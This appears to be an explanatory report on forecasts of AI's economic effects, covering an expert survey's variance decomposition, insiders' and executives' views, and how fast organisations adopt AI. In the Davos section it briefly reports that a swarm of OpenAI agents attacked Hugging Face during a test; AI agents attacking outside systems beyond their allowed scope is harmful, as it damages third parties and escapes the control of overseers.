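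To explain why AI that outperforms most workers would add only a percentage point to growth, economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption in their written answers, pointing out that electrification and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, trade wars and lower immigration. Some noted that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. The Forecasting Research Institute found that respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles, and some doubted that American GDP would still be a useful measure in such a world.

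The median forecasts don't show how uncertain individual economists were. Under rapid progress, the typical economist's 80% range for annual growth in 2045–2049 ran from 1% to 7%. Growth of 1% would be weak by recent standards, while 7% would double the economy about every ten years.

Respondents also gave their views on six policies, and their answers suggest that people who agree on a forecast can still favour different policies. Economists expected a federal job guarantee to raise labour-force participation more than any other policy, yet only 13.7% of them supported it, compared with 57.1% of the public. Support for a universal basic income of $1,000 a month was 37.4% among economists and 47.9% among the public. Economists preferred retraining for displaced workers, which 71.8% supported. The public's economic forecasts differed only modestly from the economists', so differences in forecasts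 explain little of the gap in support for the job guarantee.

### Dividing up the disagreement

To find out where disagreement comes from, Karger and colleagues used a *variance decomposition*, which splits the total spread of forecasts into parts with different causes. They first turned each respondent's low, central and high forecasts into a full probability distribution. They had asked for low and high forecasts only for the unconditional case and the rapid scenario, so for the slow and moderate scenarios together they inferred the distribution that would make the respondent's other answers consistent.

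The analysis leaves out respondents for whom no such distribution exists. The paper's text gives the share of economists' distributions dropped for this reason as 11–21%, depending on the question, but its table gives 6–16%.

The next step is to imagine drawing a scenario at random, then a respondent, then an outcome from that respondent's distribution. The variance of the outcomes has four parts:

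total variance = own uncertainty within a scenario + disagreement within a scenario + own uncertainty about the scenario + disagreement about the scenario

The second part measures how much respondents disagree about the economy when they assume the same scenario. The fourth measures how much they disagree about which scenario will happen, so it represents disagreement about capabilities. The other two measure each respondent's uncertainty about their own forecasts.

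| Share of total variance | Own uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement within a scenario | Own uncertainty about the scenario | Disagreement about the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, growth to 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Economists, growth to 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Economists, participation in 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Economists, wealth share in 2050 | 79.0% | 19.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
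| AI experts, growth to 2050 | 65.1% | 31.1% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| AI experts, participation in 2050 | 34.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.7% |

In every row, experts disagree far more about what would happen within a given scenario than about which scenario will occur. Disagreement within scenarios makes up about 98% of all disagreement in economists' growth forecasts to 2030 (16.1 out of 16.4). AI experts disagree with one another about the long run even more than economists do, especially about how many people will still be in the labour force.

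About three-quarters or more of the variance in economists' growth forecasts comes from individual economists' uncertainty about their own answers, rather than from disagreement between them. Two economists with different central forecasts will often have ranges that overlap almost completely, so neither would be very surprised if the other were right.

A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion without any fitted distributions. Karger and colleagues split economists at the median probability they gave to rapid progress. Those above the median forecast slightly higher unconditional growth than those below, but the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily.

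### Why beliefs about capability matter so little here

The derivation in the paper implies a simple formula for the fourth part:

disagreement about the scenario = variance of respondents' probabilities of rapid progress × (gap between the average outcomes in the two scenarios)²

For economists' forecasts to 2030, the published shares imply that average growth in the rapid scenario differs by only about one percentage point from average growth in the slow and moderate scenarios combined. If two economists agreed on everything else, but one was certain of rapid progress and the other was certain it would not happen, their growth forecasts would therefore differ by about a point.

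A simplified example shows how much depends on this gap. Suppose growth is 2% under slow progress, 2.5% under moderate progress and 3.5% under rapid progress. Weighted by the economists' average probabilities, expected growth is about 2.4%. Either raising growth under rapid progress to 10% or changing the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress to 20%, 30% and 50% would increase this forecast.

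| Expected growth | Economists' probabilities | Probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress means 3.5% growth | 2.4% | 2.9% |
| Rapid progress means 10% growth | 3.4% | 6.2% |

Starting from the economists' position, changing the economic assumptions raises expected growth by about twice as much as changing the probabilities. But the probabilities matter much more to the forecasts of people who expect capability to have large effects. For someone who already thinks rapid progress means 10% growth, the same change in probabilities raises expected growth from 3.4% to 6.2%.

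The paper's own worked example supports the same point, although it serves another purpose there. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth, while another gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%. Both expect growth of about 2% otherwise. Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is accounts for 11% of total variance, and disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for only 3%. So the method does not guarantee the survey's result. For the two kinds of disagreement to be equal in the economists' forecasts to 2030, the gap would have to be about seven points instead of one, if everything else stayed the same.

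Cunningham reached a different conclusion partly because he was comparing published forecasts, which span a much wider range than the survey answers. The lowest on his list is Acemoglu's, at about 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. He assumes that AI could affect 20% of tasks and that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same framework with inputs from their own reading of the research, and got a median of 0.68 points. Goldman Sachs expected 1.5 points. None of these estimates relies on AI that can do nearly every job. Most of the twentyfold difference between the lowest and the highest comes from largely economic judgements about how many tasks are worth automating, how much money that saves and how widely firms adopt AI.

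At the top of the range, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh obtained growth of 18% a year in a model in which AI can do all work within 20 years, and a model from Epoch AI produced 30%. As Cunningham argued, the difference between 1.5% and 18% depends mostly on assuming far more capable AI. These figures are model outputs, and the models' creators may not believe them. Ege Erdil, the lead author of the Epoch model, said he did not personally expect 30% average growth in the United States over the next ten years.

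The rapid scenario also creates a problem for Cunningham. In it, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical work, at no greater cost. Economists still forecast growth of 3.5% under those conditions. The scenario falls short of complete automation, so it does not match the assumptions behind the highest growth estimates. But it is close enough to suggest that many economists would reject a forecast of 18% growth even if they accepted most of its assumptions about AI.

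### How far the result can be trusted

Disagreement within a scenario can reflect more than views about the effects of AI. Two economists may give different growth forecasts for the same scenario because they disagree about immigration, trade or the birth rate. Karger and colleagues attribute within-scenario disagreement to beliefs about "the economic effects of highly capable AI systems", but about two-thirds of it in economists' growth forecasts comes from the slow and moderate scenarios. This is partly because those scenarios are more likely and so carry more weight. Relative to its weight, the rapid scenario contributes more than three times as much disagreement as the other two, so the effects of powerful AI are a source of disagreement, though not the only one.

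Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also means that when two economists disagree about which of the two will happen, the decomposition counts any resulting difference in growth as disagreement within a scenario. Economists differed more about the chance of slow progress, where the middle half of answers ran from 17% to 60%, than about the chance of rapid progress, where it ran from 7% to 20%. The effect is probably small, because their median growth forecasts for the slow and moderate scenarios differ by only 0.6 points in the period to 2030. A rough calculation from the spread of their answers suggests that correcting for it would move about 2% of total variance from the second part to the fourth. Economic disagreement would still be around seven times as large as disagreement about capabilities.

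The dates of the scenarios matter more for the long-run results. All three describe AI in 2030, but respondents forecast growth up to 20 years later. Of two people who expect moderate progress by 2030, one may expect AI to surpass people at everything by 2040 and the other may expect it to stall. They disagree about capabilities, but the decomposition counts this as disagreement about economics. If progress to 2030 is moderate, the AI experts' median growth forecast rises from 3.0% in 2025–2029 to 4.0% in 2045–2049, which suggests that some of them allowed for further AI progress after 2030.

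The forecasts to 2030 mostly avoid this problem and show the same pattern. However, the scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, while the growth forecasts cover 2025 to 2029. If the most powerful systems arrived in 2030, they would hardly affect growth in those years, and respondents would be right to expect growth to differ only slightly between scenarios.

Respondents who accepted the rapid scenario may also have imagined different things, with some picturing AI just past the threshold and others picturing something far beyond it. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say it would weaken the contrast with Cunningham. They think the effect was limited because respondents who departed from the written scenarios usually did so in the same direction, imagining faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

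The researchers kept only 27 respondents from industry, just over 1% of the 2,209 invitations they sent to company staff (before removing duplicates). About four-fifths of those invitations went to people at heavily funded AI companies and startups, and the rest to people at the developers of leading models. The published results do not compare the two groups and rarely separate company staff from policy researchers, so readers cannot tell from the paper what people at OpenAI or Anthropic think. Interviews and essays in which laboratory staff give their own views are better evidence of that. The AI experts were less alarmed than some of the industry's leaders. Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, whereas the AI experts' median forecast for 2050 was 8% even under rapid progress.

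The economists were a better sample, though those who responded were younger and more often European than all those the researchers invited, and only two came from the group chosen for being well known. When Karger and colleagues reweighted the answers by experience and region, the main results changed little.

Karger and colleagues capped growth forecasts at 10% a year and set a floor of 45% for labour-force participation forecasts, so that a few outliers would not dominate the variance. At least a quarter of AI experts gave a central forecast of 10% or more for growth in 2045–2049 under rapid progress. Without the cap, the case against Cunningham might look stronger, because a few very high forecasts for the same scenario add more to disagreement within it than to the gap between scenarios. But if those respondents gave high forecasts because they imagined more powerful AI, the method would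 misclassify their disagreement.

Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may also have relied too much on the historical data displayed prominently beside each question. If so, this would have pulled forecasts for all three scenarios towards past values and therefore closer together. That would shrink the gap in the formula and make beliefs about capability seem less important than they are.

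### What other surveys add

As a partial check, 231 experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered a shorter version of the same questions in February 2026. The median economist on the panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main study. If beliefs about capability drove growth forecasts, the panel's economists should have expected noticeably faster growth. Their median growth forecast for 2025–2029 was 2.5%, the same as in the main study. For 2045–2049 it was 3.0%, half a point higher than in the main study, but their forecast for the rapid scenario was also half a point higher, so the increase need not come from their view of capabilities. The two groups of economists also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the same people changing their minds would be.

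The panel included 51 computer scientists, a group missing from the main study. Their growth forecasts under rapid progress were similar to those of the AI experts, but they were far more pessimistic about work. Their median forecast for labour-force participation in 2050 under rapid progress was 50%, compared with 55% for the panel's economists, and at least a quarter of the computer scientists expected 30% or less. People who know the technology best may be more willing to imagine an economy that needs few workers, but technical knowledge does not make them good judges of labour markets.

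Most other surveys ask about either AI progress or its economic effects, but not both. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago has asked leading economists whether AI will substantially raise growth over the next decade. According to Karger and colleagues, most agreed that it would raise productivity but were unsure by how much. Without conditional questions, we can't tell whether they were unsure about how AI will progress or about how the economy will respond.

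Surveys of dates for AGI have the opposite limitation, because they cover only capability. In 2024 Katja Grace and colleagues published a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, used a different definition, AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If it does arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates are close to Grace's partly by chance, since "all tasks" includes physical work and the surveys were more than two years apart.

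These dates are much later than those many people in the industry give, and they may well be too late, since the institute itself thinks its median expert is underestimating progress. But they help explain the modest growth forecasts. An 80% chance of AGI this century, with even odds that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all, amounts to about a 40% chance by 2050. A typical panellist therefore thinks it more likely than not that the economy of the late 2040s will lack AGI, and can forecast 3% growth for those years while expecting very different growth once AGI exists. The rapid-scenario forecasts come closer to describing that later economy, and in them the AI experts' median is 5.3%, compared with 3.5% for the economists.

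## What people in frontier laboratories and startups say about the world after transformative AI

The survey by Karger and colleagues had only 27 industry respondents, so it reveals little about what staff at the leading laboratories believe. Most of them don't publish their views. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who lives among them in San Francisco, has asked some of them privately. The heads of several companies have described their expectations in essays and talks.

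### What researchers say off the record

Sun met individually with researchers from frontier laboratories, some friends and some strangers, and spent about an hour asking each how they thought AI would change the world. She described their answers, without naming anyone, in *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, an interview that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours recorded in June 2026 and released in July.

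Sun asked people in frontier laboratories and startups what advice they would give an ordinary American 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost all of them had no idea, and most doubted that many jobs would be left for that person. Sun found what she calls a "quiet consensus" that AI will displace workers on a large scale within a few years, especially young people and those in knowledge work. Libertarians, leftists and people with no interest in politics shared this view.

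The agreement covered only the next few years. Looking further ahead, some expected more jobs than ever. Others talked of a "permanent underclass", people who own no share of the AI economy and whose work no longer earns enough to buy one. Sun thinks the phrase is partly a dark joke. She says most people who use it expect heavy job losses and growing inequality but do not literally believe in a permanent underclass.

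A smaller group was content for AI to run society. At a workshop, one man told Sun that he worried less about what would happen to humans than about a future in which "the monkeys are still running the show", by which he meant humans. Another influential figure said he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in 1,000 years than in what happened to people next year. Sun does not think such views are common in the laboratories. Because they are preferences rather than forecasts, better evidence about AI's effects would not necessarily change them.

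Sun also asked why people who expected so much harm kept building AI. Many hoped for cures for all diseases, very cheap goods and a life free of unwanted work. Many also thought somebody would build AGI whatever they did, the belief that Fisher and Severini warn can be self-fulfilling. Some wanted to own a stake before their labour lost its value.

These are a journalist's impressions. According to her newsletter *Notes on AI, Labor, and China* (2026), Sun interviewed more than 50 technical researchers, economists and policy specialists for a New York Times essay on the same subject, reposted as *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?* (2026). But she did not draw a sample, and she does not say how many people held each view. Anonymity probably made the interviewees franker, but it also means nobody can check what they said.

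Sun also remarks in passing that a universal basic income, which many San Francisco researchers look forward to, is extremely unpopular with the public because people want to work. But in the survey by Karger and colleagues, nearly half of the public supported a basic income, and a majority supported a job guarantee. She may be right that people want to work but have overstated their opposition to a basic income.

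The survey's AI experts were calmer than Sun's researchers. Even assuming rapid progress, they typically expected more than half of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050. Both groups could be right, since a person who loses a job to AI in 2028 may have another by 2030. But the survey may also have reached a different kind of insider.

Sun told the political scientist Rory Truex that laboratory leaders sometimes promise abundance for everyone, while most of the people she speaks to expect AI to concentrate wealth and power among those who already have them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic is a partial exception, because he publicly predicts abundance and warns of this concentration.

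### Amodei: a general substitute for human thought

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes "powerful AI", a term he uses instead of AGI. Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, and work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies could run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei thought this might be one or two years away, and that it would very likely arrive within a few years, because AI has improved steadily for a decade as developers used more computing power, and AI now speeds up the development of its successors.

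Amodei thinks powerful AI could raise economic growth to a sustained 10–20% a year, which would double an economy every four to seven years. Even 10% is nearly twice the median growth that the survey's AI experts forecast if AI progress is rapid. Anthropic's own economists have published three scenarios for 2030, which are not predictions. In the one with the largest effects, AI makes the economy about a third larger, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). If that gain built up over four years, it would add about seven percentage points a year to ordinary growth, bringing the total close to the bottom of Amodei's range. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% in the same scenario, so workers as a group earn no more than they would have without AI (45% of 133 is 60).

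In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He accepts that earlier technologies did not cause lasting unemployment, and he uses farming to explain why. When machines did 90% of a farmer's work, the farmer could do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, so each hour of labour became more valuable. When machines took over nearly all farm work, people moved to factories and later to offices.

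He would bet "pretty strongly" against a repeat. AI is advancing faster than people can retrain, and it covers so much of human thought that it will be good at the new jobs as well as the old ones. It tends to progress from matching weak workers to matching strong ones in many fields at once, so it may displace people according to their general ability, which is harder to change than their occupation. He fears that those people could become an unemployed or very badly paid underclass. AI companies also look for whatever their models do badly and train the next model on it, so people may not keep the remaining 10% of a job for long.

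Much of his case depends on that last point, because even a small share of work left to humans can support a lot of employment. OpenAI's figures on its own research work suggest that gaps close quickly on average but unevenly. Its agents still failed at most tasks of some kinds, even though the company had strong reasons to fix the problem.

Amodei accepts the common objection that some firms will take years to adopt AI, but says this will only delay AI's effects, since startups will either help those firms or replace them. He thinks manual work is also at risk, because AI will speed up robotics. He is less sure about jobs that benefit from a human touch.

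Economists often reply that people would keep a comparative advantage in some tasks even if AI were better at everything. Amodei answers that their wages might then be very low. Suppose an AI agent does in one hour what takes a person 1,000 hours, and an hour of its computing time costs $10. Nobody would pay the person more than a cent an hour for that work, and managing them would cost more than that. But if chips were so scarce that an hour of computing cost $10,000, the person could earn up to $10 an hour. His conclusion therefore depends as much on the price of computing as on the ability of the models.

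His political forecast follows from his economic one. He believes democracy rests on governments needing their people's work, and that citizens could lose their influence if that need disappears. He imagines AI companies and their suppliers with about $3 trillion in annual revenue and a value of $30 trillion, and personal fortunes well into the trillions. For comparison, John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American GDP, or $600 billion in today's economy, and Elon Musk's had already passed that.

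Amodei does not regard this outcome as settled. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he called significant and lasting job loss no more than "a decent possibility". He favours taxes and income support to share the gains, and he expects people to find purpose in a world where AI does everything better, as they still do in chess. In a more recent essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he still expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but argues that companies must slow down so that safety work can catch up. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he argues that the odds of disaster depend on what developers and governments choose to do, and rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. He therefore disagrees with the researchers who told Sun that the path was already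 set, although he too considers a complete halt infeasible.

### Davos: different dates and different missing pieces

Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, discussed these questions in January 2026 at a World Economic Forum session in Davos called "The Day After AGI". According to Hindustan Times' *Safety vs speed* (2026), Amodei stood by his prediction that a model would perform like a Nobel laureate in many fields by 2026 or 2027. Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030.

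The dates are closer than the headlines suggested. Hassabis's even odds by 2030 leave some chance of 2027, and Amodei said the exact timing was hard to know. They were also forecasting different things. Amodei's forecast would come true first if a system could do prize-winning work in biology and mathematics but still lacked some ability that an ordinary person has.

Amodei and Hassabis differed more clearly about what was missing. Amodei relied on a feedback loop in which models that write code help to build better models. His forecast about software engineers, made in the same session, was part of that argument, since he went on to say that the open question was how fast the loop would close. According to an unofficial summary by Stellar Moments, Hassabis was cautious because the natural sciences are much harder to automate than code and mathematics. A computer can check answers in code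 and mathematics, but in the natural sciences somebody has to think of a good hypothesis and then test it in a laboratory. If the loop is not enough by itself, he thought AI would also need "world models", which represent how the physical world behaves, and continual learning, which lets a model keep learning after training ends.

Events since January partly support both Hassabis and Amodei. AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and coding, as Hassabis's argument implies, and models still do badly at open-ended research design. But research at Anthropic has sped up, which shows that the loop is accelerating development even though nobody has closed it yet. Amodei's forecast does not depend on the loop closing completely.

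Hassabis said he would prefer a somewhat slower pace, to give society time to get things right. Amodei replied, "I prefer your timelines", but said that companies could not simply slow down while geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology. By September he was proposing that companies slow down because, he said, AI's contribution to its own development had accelerated since the summer and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. He was still concerned about China, and he paired the proposal with limits on chip exports.

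Hassabis has said less than Amodei about the economy after AGI. In a World Economic Forum transcript, he describes what happens after AGI as "uncharted". He told The Guardian in 2025 that the change could be ten times bigger than the industrial revolution and perhaps ten times faster, and could lead to "radical abundance" if people shared the gains fairly. He left the question of fair sharing to politics, so he was optimistic about the technology but did not forecast incomes.

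### Altman, Zuckerberg and the founders of Mechanize

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a milder account in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He expected AI to produce new insights in 2026, which that year's mathematical proofs bear out, and thought useful robots might follow in 2027. In the 2030s, he wrote, intelligence and energy would become extremely plentiful. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but the world would grow rich so quickly that governments could consider policies they could not afford before, and people would find new things to do. Altman expects much the same capabilities as Amodei but has more faith that people will adjust as they have in the past. He does not explain why AI would be worse than people at the new jobs, which is where Amodei thinks the old pattern will break.

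Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argued in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) that superintelligence was in sight and that everyone should have their own. People would use it to pursue their own goals, spending less time on office software and more on creating things and being with others. He contrasted this with a plan he attributed to others in the industry, in which a central system does all valuable work and humanity lives on handouts. His vision depends on the tool giving power to whoever has it. But an employer could buy the same intelligence instead of hiring a person, and a personal assistant does not by itself give anyone an income.

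The startup Mechanize aims to eventually automate all work, a goal that Zuckerberg rejects. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who had all worked at Epoch AI, founded it in 2025 to build simulated workplaces for training AI agents. They put the potential market at around $60 trillion a year, their estimate of the world's total wages.

Their essay *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025) argues that physics and economic incentives determine the course of technology. Inventors often arrive at the same invention independently, so anyone who refuses to automate work merely leaves somebody else to do it. They also think the result is desirable. Even if wages fell, an enormously richer society could support people through rents, dividends and welfare payments.

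Simultaneous invention is good evidence that a technology will appear, but much weaker evidence about how soon, or on what terms a society will adopt it. The welfare argument also assumes that the state is willing to pay. Amodei fears that a government that didn't need its citizens' work would have less reason to look after them.

Their dates are surprisingly late. In 2025 Erdil expected AI to be able to do all remote work only around 2045. But in a 2023 paper, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, he and Besiroglu argued that economic growth of 30% a year or more was plausible once AI could replace human labour broadly. The "economic skeptics" described by Sarma and colleagues expect almost the opposite. They think AGI will come soon but have modest economic effects for a long time afterwards.

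| | Capability | Use | Growth | Income | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Nobel-level AI in most fields, perhaps by 2027 | Fast; slow firms only buy time | 10–20% a year | Extreme inequality unless governments act | Citizens may lose their leverage |
| Hassabis | Even odds of AGI by 2030 | Wants more scientific uses | Very large; no figure | Abundance if shared fairly | Wants global minimum safety standards |
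| Altman | New insights in 2026, robots perhaps in 2027 | Rapid | Very fast in the 2030s; no figure | Many jobs go, new ones appear | Wants superintelligence spread widely |
| Zuckerberg | Superintelligence "in sight" | Through personal assistants | No figure | Rejects a life on handouts | Individuals direct their own AI |
| Mechanize founders | All remote work around 2045 (Erdil) | Competition makes it inevitable | 30% or more is plausible | Wages may fall; capital and welfare replace them | Society cannot choose a different path |

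People who expect powerful AI soon do not share one view of its effect on the economy. Amodei and Altman expect similar systems at similar times but disagree about whether workers will adjust. Amodei and the founders of Mechanize agree that AI could replace human labour in general, although their dates are almost 20 years apart. They disagree about whether that would be good. Amodei calls lasting job loss dangerous, while the founders think the resulting world is worth building.

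### How far public statements show what insiders believe

All these speakers have a commercial interest in what they say. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports Amodei's call for a slower pace alongside Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public and a $20 billion fundraising by xAI, whose head, Elon Musk, endorsed the call. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some readers took Amodei's essay for a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's share sale, while others thought he asked for far too little. Quartz read his January essay as partly a "positioning statement". The suspicion is reasonable, because a prediction that AI will replace most workers also implies to investors that the market is as large as the wage bill, and a warning that a product is dangerous implies that it is powerful.

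Amodei denies that he is playing the "prophet of doom" and says he talks about job losses so that governments and companies have time to prepare. He thinks people worry about AI because the risks are real, and that better marketing would not help. By September, the laboratories were panicking about how much the public disliked AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

Sun's explanation is that for about five years the companies were talking mainly to investors and a small pool of researchers. Many of those researchers cared about safety, so an executive who didn't had a reason to pretend. The public heard the same statements later and was appalled. A statement can therefore help a company hire and raise money even if it damages the company's reputation with everyone else. Sun adds that Altman sounds like he is changing his story when he now says he wants AI to be a tool and not a replacement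 for people, because the earlier warnings are on record.

Amodei says that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He offers this as evidence that competition can improve safety, but it also means that a rival's new enthusiasm for safety may be motivated by hiring. When Altman agreed in September on the need to "pace the frontier", The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quoted him as saying that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. That may well be true, but OpenAI also competes with Anthropic for the same researchers.

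Critics also accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors. Anthropic's June proposal would require outside testing of models above a certain level of computing power and let the government block dangerous ones. The threshold would exempt small developers, and the rules would apply to Anthropic too. A limit on the pace of progress is harder to defend against this accusation, because it could preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when it begins. Alberto reports that China's Global Times made that complaint on behalf of Chinese developers.

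The best argument for taking insiders seriously is that they see the evidence earlier. Axios reports that laboratories work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on future models months in advance. In January, Amodei cited the next few months' models as a reason for his confidence. Models have repeatedly beaten outsiders' forecasts, which gives this argument some weight. But knowing a model's abilities a few months early doesn't help insiders predict tax policy in 2040. Insiders also know how quickly their customers adopt AI and how it changes their own work, but they can overgeneralize from this experience. For example, Boris Cherny, whose team's code was almost all AI-generated, suggested that the title of software engineer might disappear by the end of 2026.

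Agreement among insiders is weaker evidence than their numbers suggest, partly because someone who doubts that AI will change much has little reason to join a laboratory. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Sun for 80,000 Hours, describes a community where many people live together, read the same books and go to the same parties, and Sun agrees that this insularity helps divide it from the public. Its members have probably influenced one another, so their forecasts are not independent.

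People's actions can reveal more than their words, but actions also have more than one explanation. A friend of Sun's at Berkeley estimated that half of her doctoral cohort was graduating early to join AI laboratories. Some may fear the permanent underclass, but the laboratories also pay extremely well. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which fits Amodei's warnings about inequality and would still leave them very rich. Statements that could embarrass an employer are better evidence of sincerity. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The company's head of alignment science, who still works there, then put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at over 10%. Sun had heard similar figures in private, so on this subject at least, some insiders say much the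 same in public as off the record.

Outsiders may soon depend less on AI companies' own claims about what their models can do. Anthropic has begun working with independent evaluators who have much the same access as employees, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. The evaluators will be able to check what an unreleased model can do and whether the company follows its own safety rules, but they will know no more than anyone else about what happens to wages once customers start using the model.

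## From capability to use: how fast organisations hand work to AI

Anthropic and OpenAI handed most of their coding to AI early, but they build the models and employ people who are keen to use them. An insurer or a hospital can buy the same models but must still learn when they fail, decide who is responsible for mistakes and change how its staff work. People who largely agree about what AI will be able to do in the next few years disagree about whether such changes will eventually take about a year or several decades.

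### What has to happen before an organisation relies on a model

A model can do well on a test and still not be ready for the job. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, gives two results for models available in March 2026. On 220 office tasks with clear instructions, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a professional's 83% of the time. On freelance projects that take people several days, the best model reached a human standard only 4.17% of the time. Newer models probably do better at both, but a firm that had seen only the first result would have greatly overestimated how well the models could do the freelance projects. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* argues that this pattern is general, because the tasks easiest to turn into a benchmark tend to be the least like professional work.

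Rare failures matter more in an organisation's work than in a benchmark score. Suppose an AI system processes 10,000 insurance claims a month and gets 99% of them right. It makes 100 mistakes, and staff have to check all 10,000 claims to find them unless something flags the doubtful ones. People make mistakes too, but Tawil points out that AI's errors may be different and harder to catch. Rare cases are also why developers needed more than two decades to make self-driving cars reliable.

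The firm then has to connect the system to its records, which may sit in dozens of old programs in incompatible formats, and guard against the security holes this creates. It may also have to reorganise. Factories got the full benefit of electric power only after owners redesigned the factory floor, which took more than 40 years. Someone also has to be legally responsible for the result. In medicine, law and finance, licensing rules restrict which tasks an AI system may do.

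Better models could shorten some of these steps. For example, a strong coding agent could write the software that connects it to old records, but it could not change a licensing law.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published their essay "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades. They divide the process into four stages: invention, innovation, early adoption and adaptation. Narayanan gives an example from software in his slides based on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. Invention produces a language model, and innovation turns it into a code editor. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps. In the adaptation stage, the industry might write a separate program for each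 customer instead of selling one program to hundreds of companies. Adaptation is the slowest stage because business models, laws and habits all have to change.

In their newsletter's guide to "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep improving fast. They were puzzled when disappointment with GPT-5 won them new supporters, and they say a breakthrough shouldn't lose them any. They argue that earlier software has already sped up the easy parts of most work, so AI often speeds up steps that weren't causing the delay. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. In law, AI may help both sides of a dispute produce more documents without improving the outcome.

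Narayanan and Kapoor also think most talk of rapid adoption confuses deployment, making a capability available, with diffusion, which depends on how much people use it and for what. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical reply, quotes an example from their essay in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but those uses included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

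Another of their examples supports their argument less well. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. With GPT-5, OpenAI automated the choice of when to use thinking, and use rose dramatically. Users had been slow to change their habits, but the product update made the change unnecessary. Product design may remove some other barriers to diffusion just as easily, but it can't remove a licensing law.

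Narayanan and Kapoor expect 2027 to look much like 2025, but they decline to describe 2035 or 2045. They think the outcome will depend heavily on choices people have yet to make, and they call their view a prescription as well as a prediction. Their position is reasonable, but it includes few claims that critics can check.

### The AI 2027 authors' case for about a year

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote AI 2027, debated Narayanan on the Limitless Podcast in 2025. He agreed that diffusion was slow and said it was going about as fast as he had predicted. In AI 2027, the economy still looks in 2027 much as it did in 2025 and changes only in 2028, because the important changes happen first inside AI companies. There, AI automates coding, then AI research, and then becomes superintelligent, meaning better than the best humans at every important cognitive task.

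Kokotajlo expects bottlenecks after that point too, but thinks society would get through them in about a year instead of 20. One reason is competition. If American and Chinese leaders each fear losing to the other, they may cut regulations and build special economic zones for AI-run industry, much as the United States converted car factories to build aircraft in the Second World War. The other reason is the AI's ability. Kokotajlo estimates that SpaceX gets things done about five times as fast as Boeing. He reasons that if the best people can outpace an ordinary firm by that much, AI that is better than the best people might be three to five times faster again. A transformation on the scale of the wartime one would then take a fifth to a third of the time.

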